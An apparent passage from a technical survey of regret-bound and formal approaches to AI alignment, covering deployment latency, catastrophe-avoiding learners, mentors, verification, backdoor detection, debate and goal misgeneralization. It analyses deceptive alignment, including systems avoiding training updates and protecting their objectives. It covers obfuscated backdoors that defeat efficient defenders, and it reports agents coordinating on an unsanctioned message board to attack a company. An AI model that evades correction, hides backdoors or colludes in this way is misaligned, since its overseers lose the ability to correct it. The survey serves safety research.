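Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected utility if the system outputs $y$ in round $t$ and an aligned system, one that pursues the intended aims, makes every later decision. The argument uses two quantities:

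- $\rho$ is the largest difference in $U_t$ between any two outputs, so it limits how much harm one decision can do.
- The latency $k$ is the number of decisions a system takes before its designers can retrain it on their results.

The goal is a total utility that falls short of an aligned system's by at most the order of $\rho k\sqrt{T}$.

1. Let $y_t$ be the system's output in round $t$, and let $y_t^*$ be the output of an equally capable aligned system in the same situation. Aligned decisions throughout would yield $U_1(y_1^*)$. The system actually achieves $U_T(y_T)$.
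2. Since $U_t$ already assumes aligned decisions after round $t$, we have $U_{t+1}(y_{t+1}^*) = U_t(y_t)$ on average.
3. The intermediate terms therefore cancel:

$$U_1(y_1^*) - U_T(y_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(U_t(y_t^*) - U_t(y_t)\big).$$

4. The right-hand side is a regret, with the aligned system as the comparator. If the loss is convex and the comparator is fixed, online gradient descent keeps it to order $\rho\sqrt{T}$ at a latency of 1. The goal allows $k$ times as much at a latency of $k$.

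$U_t$ includes every later consequence of a decision, so $\rho$ accounts for irreversible harm. In the earlier example where starting with action A instead of B raises every later loss, $\rho$ is $T-1$, so the bound guarantees nothing.

With $\rho = 1$ and a million decisions, at most a million units of utility are at stake.

| Latency $k$ | $\rho k\sqrt{T}$ | Share of the total at stake |
| --- | --- | --- |
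| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 100,000 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 100% |

At a latency of 1,000, the bound guarantees nothing. At a latency of 100, bringing the share down to 1% takes 100 million decisions. These figures may be too pessimistic, because the regret bound for convex losses that arrive in batches of $k$ grows only with $\sqrt{kT}$. That would be about 1% of the total at a latency of 100 and 3% at 1,000.

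Latency is measured in decisions, not days, so it rises with the number of copies of a system that act at once. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 OpenAI agents shared an unsanctioned message board between July 8 and 13, 2026, and that about 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. If 700 agents each took 100 actions between updates, the latency $k$ would be 70,000, and the bound would guarantee nothing for the first 5 billion decisions.

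### What continued training corrects

Deceptive alignment benefits a system only if training ends. In the example with five runs, if designers kept training the system after every run, its first visit to corner B would lead to a correction, so waiting would gain it nothing. With a latency of $k$, it could make about $k$ such visits before the correction. The argument holds even if the system has the wrong objective, as long as bad decisions produce high losses and the updates respond to them.

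The correction may be narrow. An update after the first blue door could teach the agent to go to blue doors without removing its interest in red objects, so it might make another error in another unfamiliar maze. A regret bound limits the total loss from such errors, but it is not evidence that the agent's objective has improved.

The argument also takes $U_t$ as given, although nobody can compute it. The best decision may depend on facts that no feedback will reveal for years. A more realistic goal is to do as well as an aligned system in expectation, according to someone's judgment, rather than on every possible sequence. This gives up part of the appeal of regret bounds and brings back the problem of observed losses that differ from true ones. The argument is meant to isolate the task of finding a good objective and does not solve it.

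A situation can be unsafe even when each decision in it has low stakes. In a world with so many safeguards that any large change takes thousands of small steps, AI systems could still make things steadily worse if people did not understand the individual steps.

### The case for neural networks

Step 4 requires convex losses, which neural networks generally lack, so the argument for networks is heuristic. It replaces the best weights as the comparator with the best system that gradient descent could have learned. This weaker comparator may be enough, because any failure of gradient descent to find the best weights affects aligned and misaligned systems alike. Any satisfactory alignment method must also come with an explanation of why an aligned system is not much harder to find than a misaligned one of equal ability. Given such an explanation, gradient descent should have low regret against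 the aligned system too.

Step 4 also assumes a fixed comparator, but a system's aligned counterpart changes as the system improves. One could instead compare the system with modified versions of itself, as Blum and Mansour do, or with the most capable aligned system available at the end of training.

One weakness of this case is that "the best system that gradient descent could have learned" depends on the starting weights and the order of the data. For example, the network with two weights that starts at $(0,0)$ never moves, so it has no regret against anything it could have learned from there, yet it is wrong in every round. The case also assumes that aligned systems are easy to find, which may be the hardest part of alignment to establish.

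Another difficulty is that Blum and Mansour's bounds for comparisons with modified versions apply to algorithms built for that purpose, not to plain gradient descent. Training on sampled outputs also needs exploration. If a system gives the right answer with probability one in a billion, it will take about a billion attempts to produce it once and learn that it was better. The argument assumes some random exploration, but a system that understands its training might avoid outputs that would cause training to change it.

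When the heuristic case appeared in 2021, experiments with online training were broadly consistent with it. These results are reasonable evidence about ordinary learning, but much weaker evidence about systems that anticipate their updates and try to influence them.

### How many wrong objectives would correct themselves?

Alignment researchers disagree about how far continued training would correct wrong objectives. On the optimistic view, it would correct most of them. When the agent follows a plan that looks good only because of its wrong objective, it gets a low reward, and the next update lowers its estimate of similar plans. For example, a chess program that learns early that losing its queen is bad can still discover later that sacrificing the queen sometimes wins.

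This view allows for two exceptions. The agent might do something irreversible, such as editing its own reward function or copying itself to other computers, or it might deliberately avoid the situations that would correct it.

Critics reply that this works only in situations slightly different from earlier ones, where the reward still distinguishes good decisions from bad ones. Their example is whether to care about minds that run on computers. A person's innate rewards don't penalize either answer, so experience alone would not correct a wrong one. They also expect a sufficiently coherent system to protect its objective from further change. Finally, they point out that people can't reliably judge solutions to problems they don't understand.

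The optimists accept the last two points and treat self-protection as a case of irreversible action. The remaining dispute is mostly about how much of the danger lies in the exceptions. The optimists seem right about ordinary mistakes, which produce clear feedback and do little harm. But a capable system with its own aims would have reason to look for the exceptions, so their rarity in ordinary training is not very reassuring.

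### Bandits with catastrophes

Feedback comes too late if a single decision can cause irreparable harm. Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) proposed a general model of such failures. The model assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does, which is a strong assumption if the environment can do anything a computer can.

A later post, *Online Learning 2*, describes an idea of the researcher Jessica Taylor's for a bandit version of the problem. The learner has to choose one of $K$ experts. Following an expert yields a reward $R$ of at most $b$ and carries a probability $C$ of catastrophe, and the learner's payoff is

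$$R - \frac{C}{\tau}.$$

The risk tolerance $\tau$ determines how heavily catastrophes count. If $\tau$ is one in a million, a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe cancels one unit of reward. The learner first explores, and catastrophes during this phase do no harm because they happen in a simulation or because human overseers only evaluate the proposed actions. It then commits to one expert.

To find an expert within $\varepsilon$ of the best with probability $1-\delta$, a standard bandit algorithm needs on the order of

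$$\frac{K\,(b + 1/\tau)^2\,\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

exploration steps. With ten experts, $b = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and the same $\tau$, that is about $3\times10^{15}$. The number is so large because dangerous inputs may be very rare, and random sampling seldom finds them.

Taylor proposes sampling more often where the learner estimates that danger is more likely. The learner then reweights its observations to correct for the extra sampling, much as Exp3 divides a loss by the probability of observing it. It also caps the penalty for risk. The cap does not change which expert is best, because one expert is assumed to be completely safe and would outperform any expert risky enough to reach the cap.

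The learner's guess about where catastrophes occur must contain a grain of truth, meaning that for every expert, it assigns each dangerous input at least $1/a$ of the probability that the true distribution of catastrophes assigns it, for some known constant $a$. The term $1/\tau$ in the formula then becomes $a(b+\varepsilon)$. With $a = 100$, the number of steps falls to about 37 million.

*Online Learning 2* acknowledges that such a guess may be very hard to find. The separate exploration phase is also a problem, because a system that can escape its simulation can do real harm while exploring.

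Another version removes the separate phases and lets an adversary set the rewards and risks. In each round, the learner picks an option and then decides at random whether to test it or use it. Testing reveals the option's reward and risk but earns nothing, while using it earns the payoff but reveals nothing. Over $T$ rounds, regret and the number of tests can both be of order $T^{5/6}$, whatever the risk tolerance. Ignoring constants, that is 100,000 tests in a million rounds.

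However, the learner needs an estimate of how often to test each option that is never too low. For a sufficiently risky option, the estimate must be that every use needs a test. The learner is therefore given a reliable warning before any serious catastrophe, and recognizing such danger is a large part of what one would want it to learn.

### Asking a mentor for help

A human supervisor can provide such warnings. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) studies an agent that can query a mentor, such as a doctor who oversees a medical AI system. In each round, the agent sees an input $x_t$ and either picks an action $y_t$ itself or asks the mentor and takes the recommended action.

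The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, provided none has happened before. The chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is the product of the payoffs. Small shortfalls in every round reduce a product by a much larger proportion than they reduce a sum. An agent with a 99.99% chance of avoiding catastrophe in each round has only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 rounds.

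If $\pi^m(x)$ is the mentor's action on input $x$, the agent's regret is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

Total regret has to tend to zero as $T$ grows, which is much more demanding than the usual requirement that average regret tend to zero. In their conference presentation, Plaut and colleagues compare the logarithms of the two products rather than the products themselves. The difference matters when the mentor is also likely to fail. If the mentor has a 1% chance of avoiding catastrophe and the agent has a 0.0001% chance, the products differ by less than 0.01, but their logarithms differ by about 9.

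The agent never observes the payoffs, since in reality people see whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's actions, so it needs some way to apply them to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues call their assumption local generalization:

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

If the mentor's action was safe for one input, it is nearly as safe for a similar input, and the constant $L$ limits how quickly the risk can rise with distance.

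Even with this assumption, any algorithm must either query the mentor in a fixed share of rounds or cause a catastrophe almost surely in the worst case. The proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and advice about one section gives no information about the others.

With a million rounds of random inputs, 10,000 sections, $L = 1$ and 1,000 queries, at least 90% of the sections never receive a query. The agent has to guess in those sections and is wrong about half the time. Each wrong action carries an average one-in-40,000 risk of catastrophe, but the agent takes about 450,000 of them. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is therefore roughly 0.001%, whereas the mentor would have avoided it with certainty.

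This construction requires mentors whose actions could follow any pattern across the sections, a class with infinite VC dimension. If the mentor's policy instead belongs to a known class that is learnable in the ordinary online game, both regret and the rate of queries tend to zero. The class must have finite Littlestone dimension, or finite VC dimension if the adversary cannot concentrate inputs too heavily in a small region.

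The algorithm for this case has two parts:

1. It runs Hedge over the possible mentor policies, updating on randomly chosen rounds in which it queries the mentor.
2. Before taking the action that Hedge proposes, it checks whether the mentor has taken the same action on a similar input in an earlier query of this kind. If not, it asks.

Hedge limits how often the agent departs from the mentor's policy, and the check for unfamiliar inputs limits the risk of each departure. It works with any detection method that reflects the right notion of distance, so the agent doesn't need to know $L$ or which features make inputs similar.

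The guarantee weakens quickly as $n$, the number of features that describe an input, grows. Regret scales as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, and the share of rounds with a query scales as $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$. The table ignores constants and logarithms.

| Features $n$ | Regret after a million rounds | Share of rounds with a query | Rounds until that share reaches 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% | $10^{6}$ |
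| 2 | 0.06 | 25% | $10^{10}$ |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% | $10^{42}$ |

The theorem guarantees little for an agent whose situation takes ten numbers to describe, though it gives only upper bounds and real problems may be easier. The algorithm also has to update a weight for every policy in a large list, and it is only as safe as its mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an application may be better avoided if it has no mentor who is almost always safe.

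### States the agent cannot leave

The mentor model deals only with avoiding catastrophe, but a useful agent must also earn rewards. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the model to Markov decision processes in which the agent may never be able to return to an earlier state. In the paper's example, an agent must choose between two unknown actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. No algorithm can do better than guess without further information.

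Some earlier work avoids this problem by comparing the agent with other policies only on the states that the agent reaches. That comparison has the same flaw as ordinary regret in the example with actions A and B. The extension instead compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state, much as policy regret does.

The proof turns an ordinary online learner into a safe agent in three steps.

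1. The learner receives feedback only on randomly chosen queries. If it would make at most $d$ errors with feedback in every round, it makes at most $dT/k$ errors on average with $k$ queries. (Here $k$ is a number of queries, not a latency.)
2. A check for unfamiliar states asks the mentor whenever no relevant earlier query is within a distance $\varepsilon$. Each remaining error then adds at most $L\varepsilon$ to the total risk.
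3. The same algorithm also has sublinear regret in rewards. The agent never observes payoffs, so its behavior is the same for all of them, and the guarantee covers payoffs based on the chances of moving to particular states.

With $d = 5$, a million rounds and 100,000 random queries, the first step allows 50 errors. If $L = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the second step limits the total risk from those errors to 0.05.

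The second step works for any learner that makes few errors, even a black box whose errors come where they do the most harm. The comparator here is the mentor's own policy, which never makes an error in predicting the mentor, so no learner can build up a lead over it. The predictor in Christiano's example therefore couldn't offset its failures with points.

A designer who used a black box in this way would still need a bound on its errors that holds in every environment, a distance measure that the black box cannot manipulate, and a trusted program to run the check and call the mentor.

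The final theorem keeps both regret and the number of queries to the mentor sublinear, even with infinitely many states. Earlier guarantees of this kind assumed finitely many states, so an agent could eventually ask the mentor about each one. Allowing infinitely many states again makes learning slow. Regret in rewards grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, so with ten features it would take about $10^{22}$ rounds for average regret to fall to 0.1, ignoring constants.

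### Abstaining when there is no mentor

A mentor may be too expensive or too slow to respond, so *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) gives the agent a different safe option. In each round, the agent either commits by following an existing policy or abstains and receives a reward of 0. The reward for committing is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. When the agent abstains, it learns nothing about the reward for committing.

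Each input is a point in space whose distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar it is. Committing is beneficial at the origin, and the reward can change by at most $L$ per unit of distance. The agent can therefore be fairly confident that committing is beneficial near the origin, but not far from it.

In this model, an algorithm that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret if very distant inputs are common enough to make the average distance infinite. Such algorithms include standard bandit algorithms that explore by first trying every option.

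Caution cannot always help either. Suppose the agent plays 10,000 rounds, every input is at distance 10,000, and $L = 1$. Committing might always yield 1 or always yield −9,999. An agent that never commits forgoes 10,000 in the first case, and one that commits once to find out loses 9,999 in the second. No algorithm can keep regret sublinear in both cases when the distance grows as fast as the number of rounds.

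Liaw and Plaut propose an algorithm that always abstains outside a trusted region around the origin. It divides the region into small cells and commits in each cell until the evidence shows that doing so is harmful. The trusted region grows with the length of the game, because a longer game can absorb larger single losses. Regret is sublinear when inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution.

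This guarantee does not hold when an adversary chooses the inputs. It also allows bad outcomes inside the trusted region, as long as they are not catastrophic. Above all, it requires an action that is always safe. For many systems that action is doing nothing, but a self-driving car in traffic does not have that option.

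## Formal models with an untrusted learner

Regret theorems assume that the learner follows its update rule. In some other formal models, the learner or the predictor it produces may be adversarial, and another party has to check it.

| Model | Adversary | What it controls | What it does not control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PAC verification | The learner | The predictor and every claim about it | The checker's own data |
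| Backdoor defense | Whoever supplies the function | The function and the distribution of inputs | The input that sets off the backdoor |
| Debate | Each debater, from the other's point of view | Its own arguments | The judge |
| Minimax regret training | A program that works for the designer | The training environments | The reward |

### Checking a predictor from an untrusted learner

Suppose a client pays an untrusted company to train a classifier. A cryptographic proof that the company ran the agreed training program would not be enough, because the company could have run it on bad data. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) ask in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* whether the client can check the classifier itself with much less data than training requires. They call this PAC verification, after probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, the standard theory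 of learning from independently drawn examples.

The company is the prover and the client is the verifier, who has some random labeled examples of its own. Let $L(h)$ be the probability that classifier $h$ mislabels a new example, and let $L(\mathcal{H})$ be the lowest such probability in a class $\mathcal{H}$. A classifier is $\varepsilon$-good if $L(h) \le L(\mathcal{H}) + \varepsilon$. The protocol must meet two conditions:

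- If the prover is honest, the verifier very probably ends up with an $\varepsilon$-good classifier.
- Whatever the prover does, even with unlimited computing power, the verifier very probably does not accept a classifier that is not $\varepsilon$-good.

Checking is easy if the class contains a perfect classifier. $L(\mathcal{H})$ is then 0, so the verifier only has to estimate $L(h)$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, about 15,000 examples give an estimate within 0.01 with 90% confidence, however complicated the class is. Learning requires on the order of $d/\varepsilon$ examples, where $d$ is the VC dimension. For a class with a VC dimension of a million, that is about 10 million examples, ignoring constants.

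When no classifier in the class is perfect, the verifier also needs to know how well the rest of the class could do. A classifier that is wrong 15% of the time might be the best in its class or one of the worst. The prover can supply a certificate of loss, which is evidence that every member of the class has at least a certain loss.

Thresholds on an interval, which label small numbers 1 and large numbers 0, are a simple example. Suppose the prover points to the number 0.4 and claims that 10% of examples lie at or below it with the label 0, and another 10% lie above it with the label 1. The verifier can confirm both shares with a random sample. Any threshold of 0.4 or more mislabels the first group, and any lower threshold mislabels the second, so every threshold has a loss of at least 10%. The threshold at 0.4 mislabels exactly these two groups, so the verifier knows that its loss of 20%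 is at most twice the lowest possible.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for a class that combines many thresholds, the prover's help cuts the number of examples the verifier needs to roughly the square root of what it would need to estimate $L(\mathcal{H})$ on its own. In another of their protocols, the prover needs labels for inputs it chooses, while the verifier needs only random examples. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) provides more general tools for designing such protocols. But Goldwasser and colleagues also construct a class for which checking takes as many examples as learning, up to a logarithmic factor.

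The guarantee limits only the average loss on the distribution that the verifier's examples come from. If the class contains a perfect classifier and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the prover can still choose 1% of inputs on which its classifier will fail.

### Detecting a backdoor

A backdoor makes a function misbehave on a rare input, called the trigger, so a check of average accuracy will probably miss it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who examines individual inputs while the function is in use. They define a game for a class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions that output 0 or 1:

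1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, picks a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs and an original function $f$ from $\mathcal{F}$.
2. A random draw from $\mathcal{D}$ determines the trigger $x^*$.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function $f^*$ from $\mathcal{F}$. It must differ from $f$ at $x^*$, but the two may disagree on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs drawn from $\mathcal{D}$.
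4. A fair coin decides whether the defender gets $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger. The defender sees a full description of the function and has to say which case it is in.

The class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if some method wins with at least that probability against every attacker.

The attacker here picks the function, a choice that regret theorems leave to the designer. It cannot pick the trigger, and defense can be impossible without this restriction. Suppose each function in $\mathcal{F}$ outputs 1 on exactly one input. An attacker who saw the trigger before choosing $f$ could choose an $f$ that outputs 1 only at the trigger and an $f^*$ that outputs 1 only at another random input. Whether the defender received $f$ or $f^*$, it would see a function with its single 1 in a random place and an unrelated random input, so it could do no better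 than guess.

With a random trigger and no limit on the defender's computing power, Christiano and colleagues prove that the highest achievable confidence is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension of $\mathcal{F}$ and $\Theta$ hides constant factors. The defender's method is to predict what a normal function would output:

1. Label $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs, rounded down, with the function it received.
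2. Use a learning algorithm to predict the output on the suspicious input from these labels.
3. Repeat this many times with new random inputs and take a majority vote. If the vote differs from the function's real output, report a backdoor.

Each sample is small enough to have at most a one-in-five chance of including an input on which $f$ and $f^*$ disagree. If it includes none, its labels are the same as those $f$ would have given, so the prediction is usually $f(x^*)$. With enough votes, the method fails with probability at most about $15d\varepsilon$. For $d = 10$ and a backdoor that affects one input in 100,000, this bound is 0.15%. For $d = 1{,}000{,}000$, the bound gives 99% confidence only if the backdoor affects fewer than about one input in 1.5 billion.

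The rarer the backdoor, the easier it is to detect in this game, because a function that differs from a normal one on very few inputs must be unusual. However, if the class can label $d$ inputs in every possible way, the attacker can make those inputs equally likely and change one label. Every labeling is then equally normal, so the defender cannot detect the change. The condition involves the VC dimension rather than the Littlestone dimension because the inputs are drawn at random, not chosen by an adversary.

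The general method takes exponential time. If a class has an efficient learning algorithm, the defender can use that algorithm in step 2, so the class also has an efficient defense.

Defending against a backdoor is sometimes much easier than learning. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about single bits of its input and outputs the label at the leaf it reaches. Suppose trees have at most 1,000 leaves, inputs are uniformly random, and a backdoor may affect at most one input in a trillion. A random input reaches a particular leaf at depth $k$ with probability $2^{-k}$. If the trigger reached a leaf of depth 19 or less in both the original and backdoored trees, the trees would disagree on at least $2^{-38}$ of all inputs, which is more than one in a trillion. So at least one of the two leaves must have depth 20 or more. A random input reaches a leaf that deep in the original tree with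 probability at most $1{,}000 \times 2^{-20}$, or about 0.1%, so the deep leaf is almost certainly in the backdoored tree. The defender can therefore flag any input that reaches a leaf of depth 20 or more.

Christiano and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defense exists for polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which can represent any efficient computation on inputs of a fixed length. The attacker scrambles the circuit so that its description does not reveal which input it treats differently. No efficient defender can then do noticeably better than guessing, even when the input it is examining is the trigger.

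"Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation" studies backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment. The original function stands for a cooperative model, the backdoored function for a deceptive one, and the trigger for a sign that training is over. The analogy is imperfect because nothing forces a deceptive model to work with a randomly chosen trigger. The paper also calls defenses based on learning unsatisfying, since a similar learning process would have produced the deceptive model in the first place. It considers inspecting how a function reaches its output, such as checking the depth of a leaf in a decision tree, more promising, but has few examples. However, real developers have access to the whole training process, unlike the defender in the game.

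### Two untrusted parties with opposite interests

Verification can take much less work with two untrusted provers who contradict each other, because the verifier only has to check where they disagree. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) considers a researcher who wants to know which of two models predicts protein interactions better. Checking a single prediction takes an expensive laboratory experiment. The researcher draws random proteins and asks both provers for the models' predictions and the correct answers. If the provers disagree anywhere, the researcher checks one disputed value and then uses the answers of whichever prover was right about it.

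One check is enough, whereas an earlier protocol with a single prover needed on the order of $1/\eta$ labeled examples, hidden from the prover, to estimate a model's error to within $\eta$, or about 100 for $\eta = 0.01$. In some settings, Canetti and colleagues can guarantee choosing a model whose loss is at most $1+\varepsilon$ times the better model's, but the provers may then need exponential time. The theorems assume that at least one prover is honest, because if both told the same lie, there would be no dispute to check. Canetti and colleagues say such protocols often seem to work when both provers are strategic and have opposite goals, but their theorems do not cover this case.

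Debate applies the same idea to arguments. As Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018, two untrusted AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a trusted human judge decides who won. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, which would make honesty the best strategy. According to a complexity theory result in the same paper, a judge who can only carry out fast computations can settle any problem in PSPACE if both debaters play optimally. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, though perhaps only in an enormous amount of time.

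Optimal play is a strong assumption, but regret theory offers a way to approximate it. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) treats debate as a repeated game in which each debater chooses from $N$ possible statements. If both debaters have low regret, their joint behavior over time approaches an equilibrium in which neither would gain by committing to a single statement.

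Hedge has low regret in this game, but it has to keep a weight for every statement, and there are $2^{1000}$ statements of 1,000 bits. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that each debater has an oracle that finds the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far. They see AI systems as natural candidates for this role. Earlier work had shown that efficient algorithms with an exact oracle cannot in general avoid regret of order $\sqrt{N}$. But if the oracle adds random noise to each statement's past score before picking the best, regret falls to order $\sqrt{T\ln N}$. Like Hannan's strategy, this is a smoothed version of following the leader. For statements of 1,000 bits and a million rounds, this bound is about 0.026 per round, ignoring constants.

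Chen and colleagues also give an algorithm with the same rate for internal regret, which measures how much a player would have gained by replacing one action with another throughout the game. In their small experiments with AI debaters, adding noise improved the outcome in some settings.

These bounds describe how quickly debaters approach an equilibrium, but they don't show whether the winning answer is true. That depends on the judge, and the evidence from human judges is mixed. According to Chen and colleagues, one group found that single-turn debates did not significantly improve judges' accuracy, but another found that debates of unlimited length did, compared with hearing from one AI system that argued for the right answer half the time.

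### Debaters that have to learn

In the game that Chen and colleagues study, an oracle gives the debaters access to the rewards, so they never have to find out what convinces the judge. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, instead treat debate as an online learning problem. Each round runs as follows:

1. The environment asks a question $x_t$ whose correct answer is 0 or 1.
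2. A debater called the Proposer suggests an answer $\hat y_t$.
3. The Proposer and a second debater, the Responder, take turns making arguments for and against it.
4. The judge's verdict $\tilde y_t$ is 0 or 1, depending on the question and the arguments.

The debaters know only a class of possible judges that contains the real one. They see the verdicts but never the correct answers. An answer is correct if the Proposer could defend it against every possible reply. A mistake is a round in which the Proposer suggests the wrong answer.

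When the two debaters are opponents, the Proposer loses a round if the verdict differs from its suggestion, and the Responder loses if the verdict agrees with it. The Responder cannot avoid losing when the Proposer suggests the correct answer with arguments that no reply can defeat. The Responder's regret is its number of losses minus the number of these irrefutable rounds, $U$. The Proposer's regret is its number of losses.

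The two regrets together limit the number of mistakes. Irrefutable rounds contain no mistakes, so there are at most $T-U$ mistakes. Exactly one debater loses in each round, so $T$ is the sum of their losses. Therefore

$$\text{mistakes} \le T - U = \text{Proposer's regret} + \text{Responder's regret}.$$

Minimizing losses would not provide this protection. In the worst case, the Responder cannot refute the Proposer and loses every round whatever it does, so every strategy is equally good by this standard, including always arguing for the Proposer's answer. Lechner and colleagues give an example in which a Responder that does this leads to at least $T/4$ mistakes on average, while debaters that minimize regret make at most 1.5.

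Even debaters that minimize regret can do badly. Another example has one special question, whose answer $b$ is unknown, and an endless list of numbered questions, whose answers the debaters know are all 0. Each debater makes a single argument, either 0 or 1. Each numbered question has a hidden bit that the Proposer has to match to make its answer irrefutable.

| Question | Proposer's argument | Verdict if the Responder argues 0 | Verdict if the Responder argues 1 |
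| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Special | Either | $b$ | $b$ |
| Numbered | Matches the hidden bit | 0 | 0 |
| Numbered | Does not match | 0 | 1 |

Cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. They answer 0 to every numbered question, and they learn $b$ from the first verdict on the special question.

Suppose the debaters are opponents, and the Responder refutes the Proposer whenever it can. If every round brings a new numbered question with a random hidden bit, the Proposer can only guess the bit, so it loses half the rounds whatever its strategy, and no Proposer can guarantee a regret below $T/2$. A Proposer that guesses at random every time it gets the special question has an expected regret of at most $T/2$, so it is optimal by this standard. If the environment asks only the special question for 10,000 rounds, this Proposer makes about 5,000 mistakes, although it could have learned the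 answer from a single verdict.

Lechner and colleagues prove only that one optimal pair of opposed debaters fails in cases like this, although they describe learning as impossible for such debaters. A Proposer that remembers the verdict on the special question also has a worst-case expected regret of $T/2$, and it makes at most one mistake on that question. The failure occurs because debaters are judged only by their worst case, and the numbered questions are so hard for an opposed Proposer that it can be optimal without learning the easy one.

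The result still suggests that rewarding debaters for winning can distract them from learning. But cooperation requires the debaters to be trustworthy. Lechner and colleagues treat cooperating debaters as a single learner that follows the best available algorithm, much as regret theorems do. The original proposal had the debaters oppose each other because either might be dishonest.

### When the judge makes mistakes

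For cooperating debaters that do not randomize, Lechner and colleagues define a debate learning dimension $d$, which equals the smallest number of mistakes they can guarantee with a reliable judge. They then allow the judge to give a wrong verdict in up to $k$ rounds. In ordinary online classification, a class with Littlestone dimension $L$ allows at most

$$k + O\!\left(\sqrt{kL} + L\right)$$

mistakes when $k$ labels are wrong. In debate, there are classes for which every learner makes at least on the order of $dk$ mistakes. A randomized strategy makes at most $16dk$ on average for any class, so this rate is the best possible up to a constant.

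For $d = L = 10$ and $k = 1{,}000$, the bound for ordinary online learning is about 1,110 mistakes, ignoring constants. The proof of the lower bound for debate gives an average of about 10,000 mistakes over 40,000 rounds. The judge is wrong in at most 2.5% of those rounds, and the debaters are wrong in at least 25%.

The lower bound uses a single question and 40 possible arguments. Either the answer is 0 and no argument changes the verdict, or the answer is 1 and exactly one argument reveals this. The debaters can try two arguments per round. With a reliable judge, they can try all 40 in 20 rounds and make 10 mistakes by alternating between the two answers. But if the judge may overlook the decisive argument 1,000 times, they have to try every argument 1,001 times to be sure, which takes about 20,000 rounds, and they are wrong in about half of them.

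In ordinary online learning, the learner receives the correct label whatever it did, so one false label misleads it once. In debate, the learner has to find the argument that produces an informative verdict, and one wrong verdict can waste the search that led to it. In this proof, an adversary chooses the judge's errors. Random errors might be less harmful, but real judges' errors may not be random, since some arguments may mislead people consistently.

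### Searching for environments that expose a wrong objective

A designer can also use an adversary to choose training environments, as in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025). Goal misgeneralization means that a system stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal, like the agent that looks for red objects instead of doors. In one of the paper's experiments, a mouse has to find cheese that is nearly always in the top left corner of a maze, so it may learn to go to the corner instead.

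Let $V(\pi;\theta)$ be the expected reward of policy $\pi$ in maze $\theta$. Regret in a maze is

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose highest regret in any maze is as low as possible. An adversary selects mazes in which the current policy has high regret, and the policy trains on them. This regret differs from regret in online learning because it compares the policy with the best one for each maze and does not add up losses over the course of learning.

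Ordinary training instead maximizes average reward over a fixed mix of mazes. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum could produce this mouse. If the cheese is away from the corner in 99% of mazes after release, the mouse could lose up to 0.99 on average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this is possible whenever the share of training mazes that distinguish the two goals is no larger than the gap training leaves between the mouse's average reward and the optimum.

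They also prove that minimax regret training rules it out. The policy observes which maze it is in, so an ideal policy would have zero regret in every maze. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of this ideal has regret at most $\varepsilon$ in every maze, and therefore on average over any mix of mazes it encounters after release. The theorem does not depend on the policy's goal.

The guarantee assumes that

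- the adversary can build the mazes in which the goals come apart;
- the reward in those mazes is correct;
- training really finds a policy that is close to the ideal.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the last assumption in three kinds of maze. They varied the share of distinguishing mazes in the training mix from 0.001% to 10%, and tested the trained agents on batches of 256 distinguishing mazes. Agents trained on randomly drawn mazes learned the wrong goal until distinguishing mazes made up roughly the following shares of the mix.

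| True goal | Wrong goal | Share needed with random training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reach the cheese | Go to the corner | 10% |
| Reach the cheese | Go to a dish that usually holds the cheese | 1% |
| Open chests, which takes keys | Collect more keys than there are chests | 10% |

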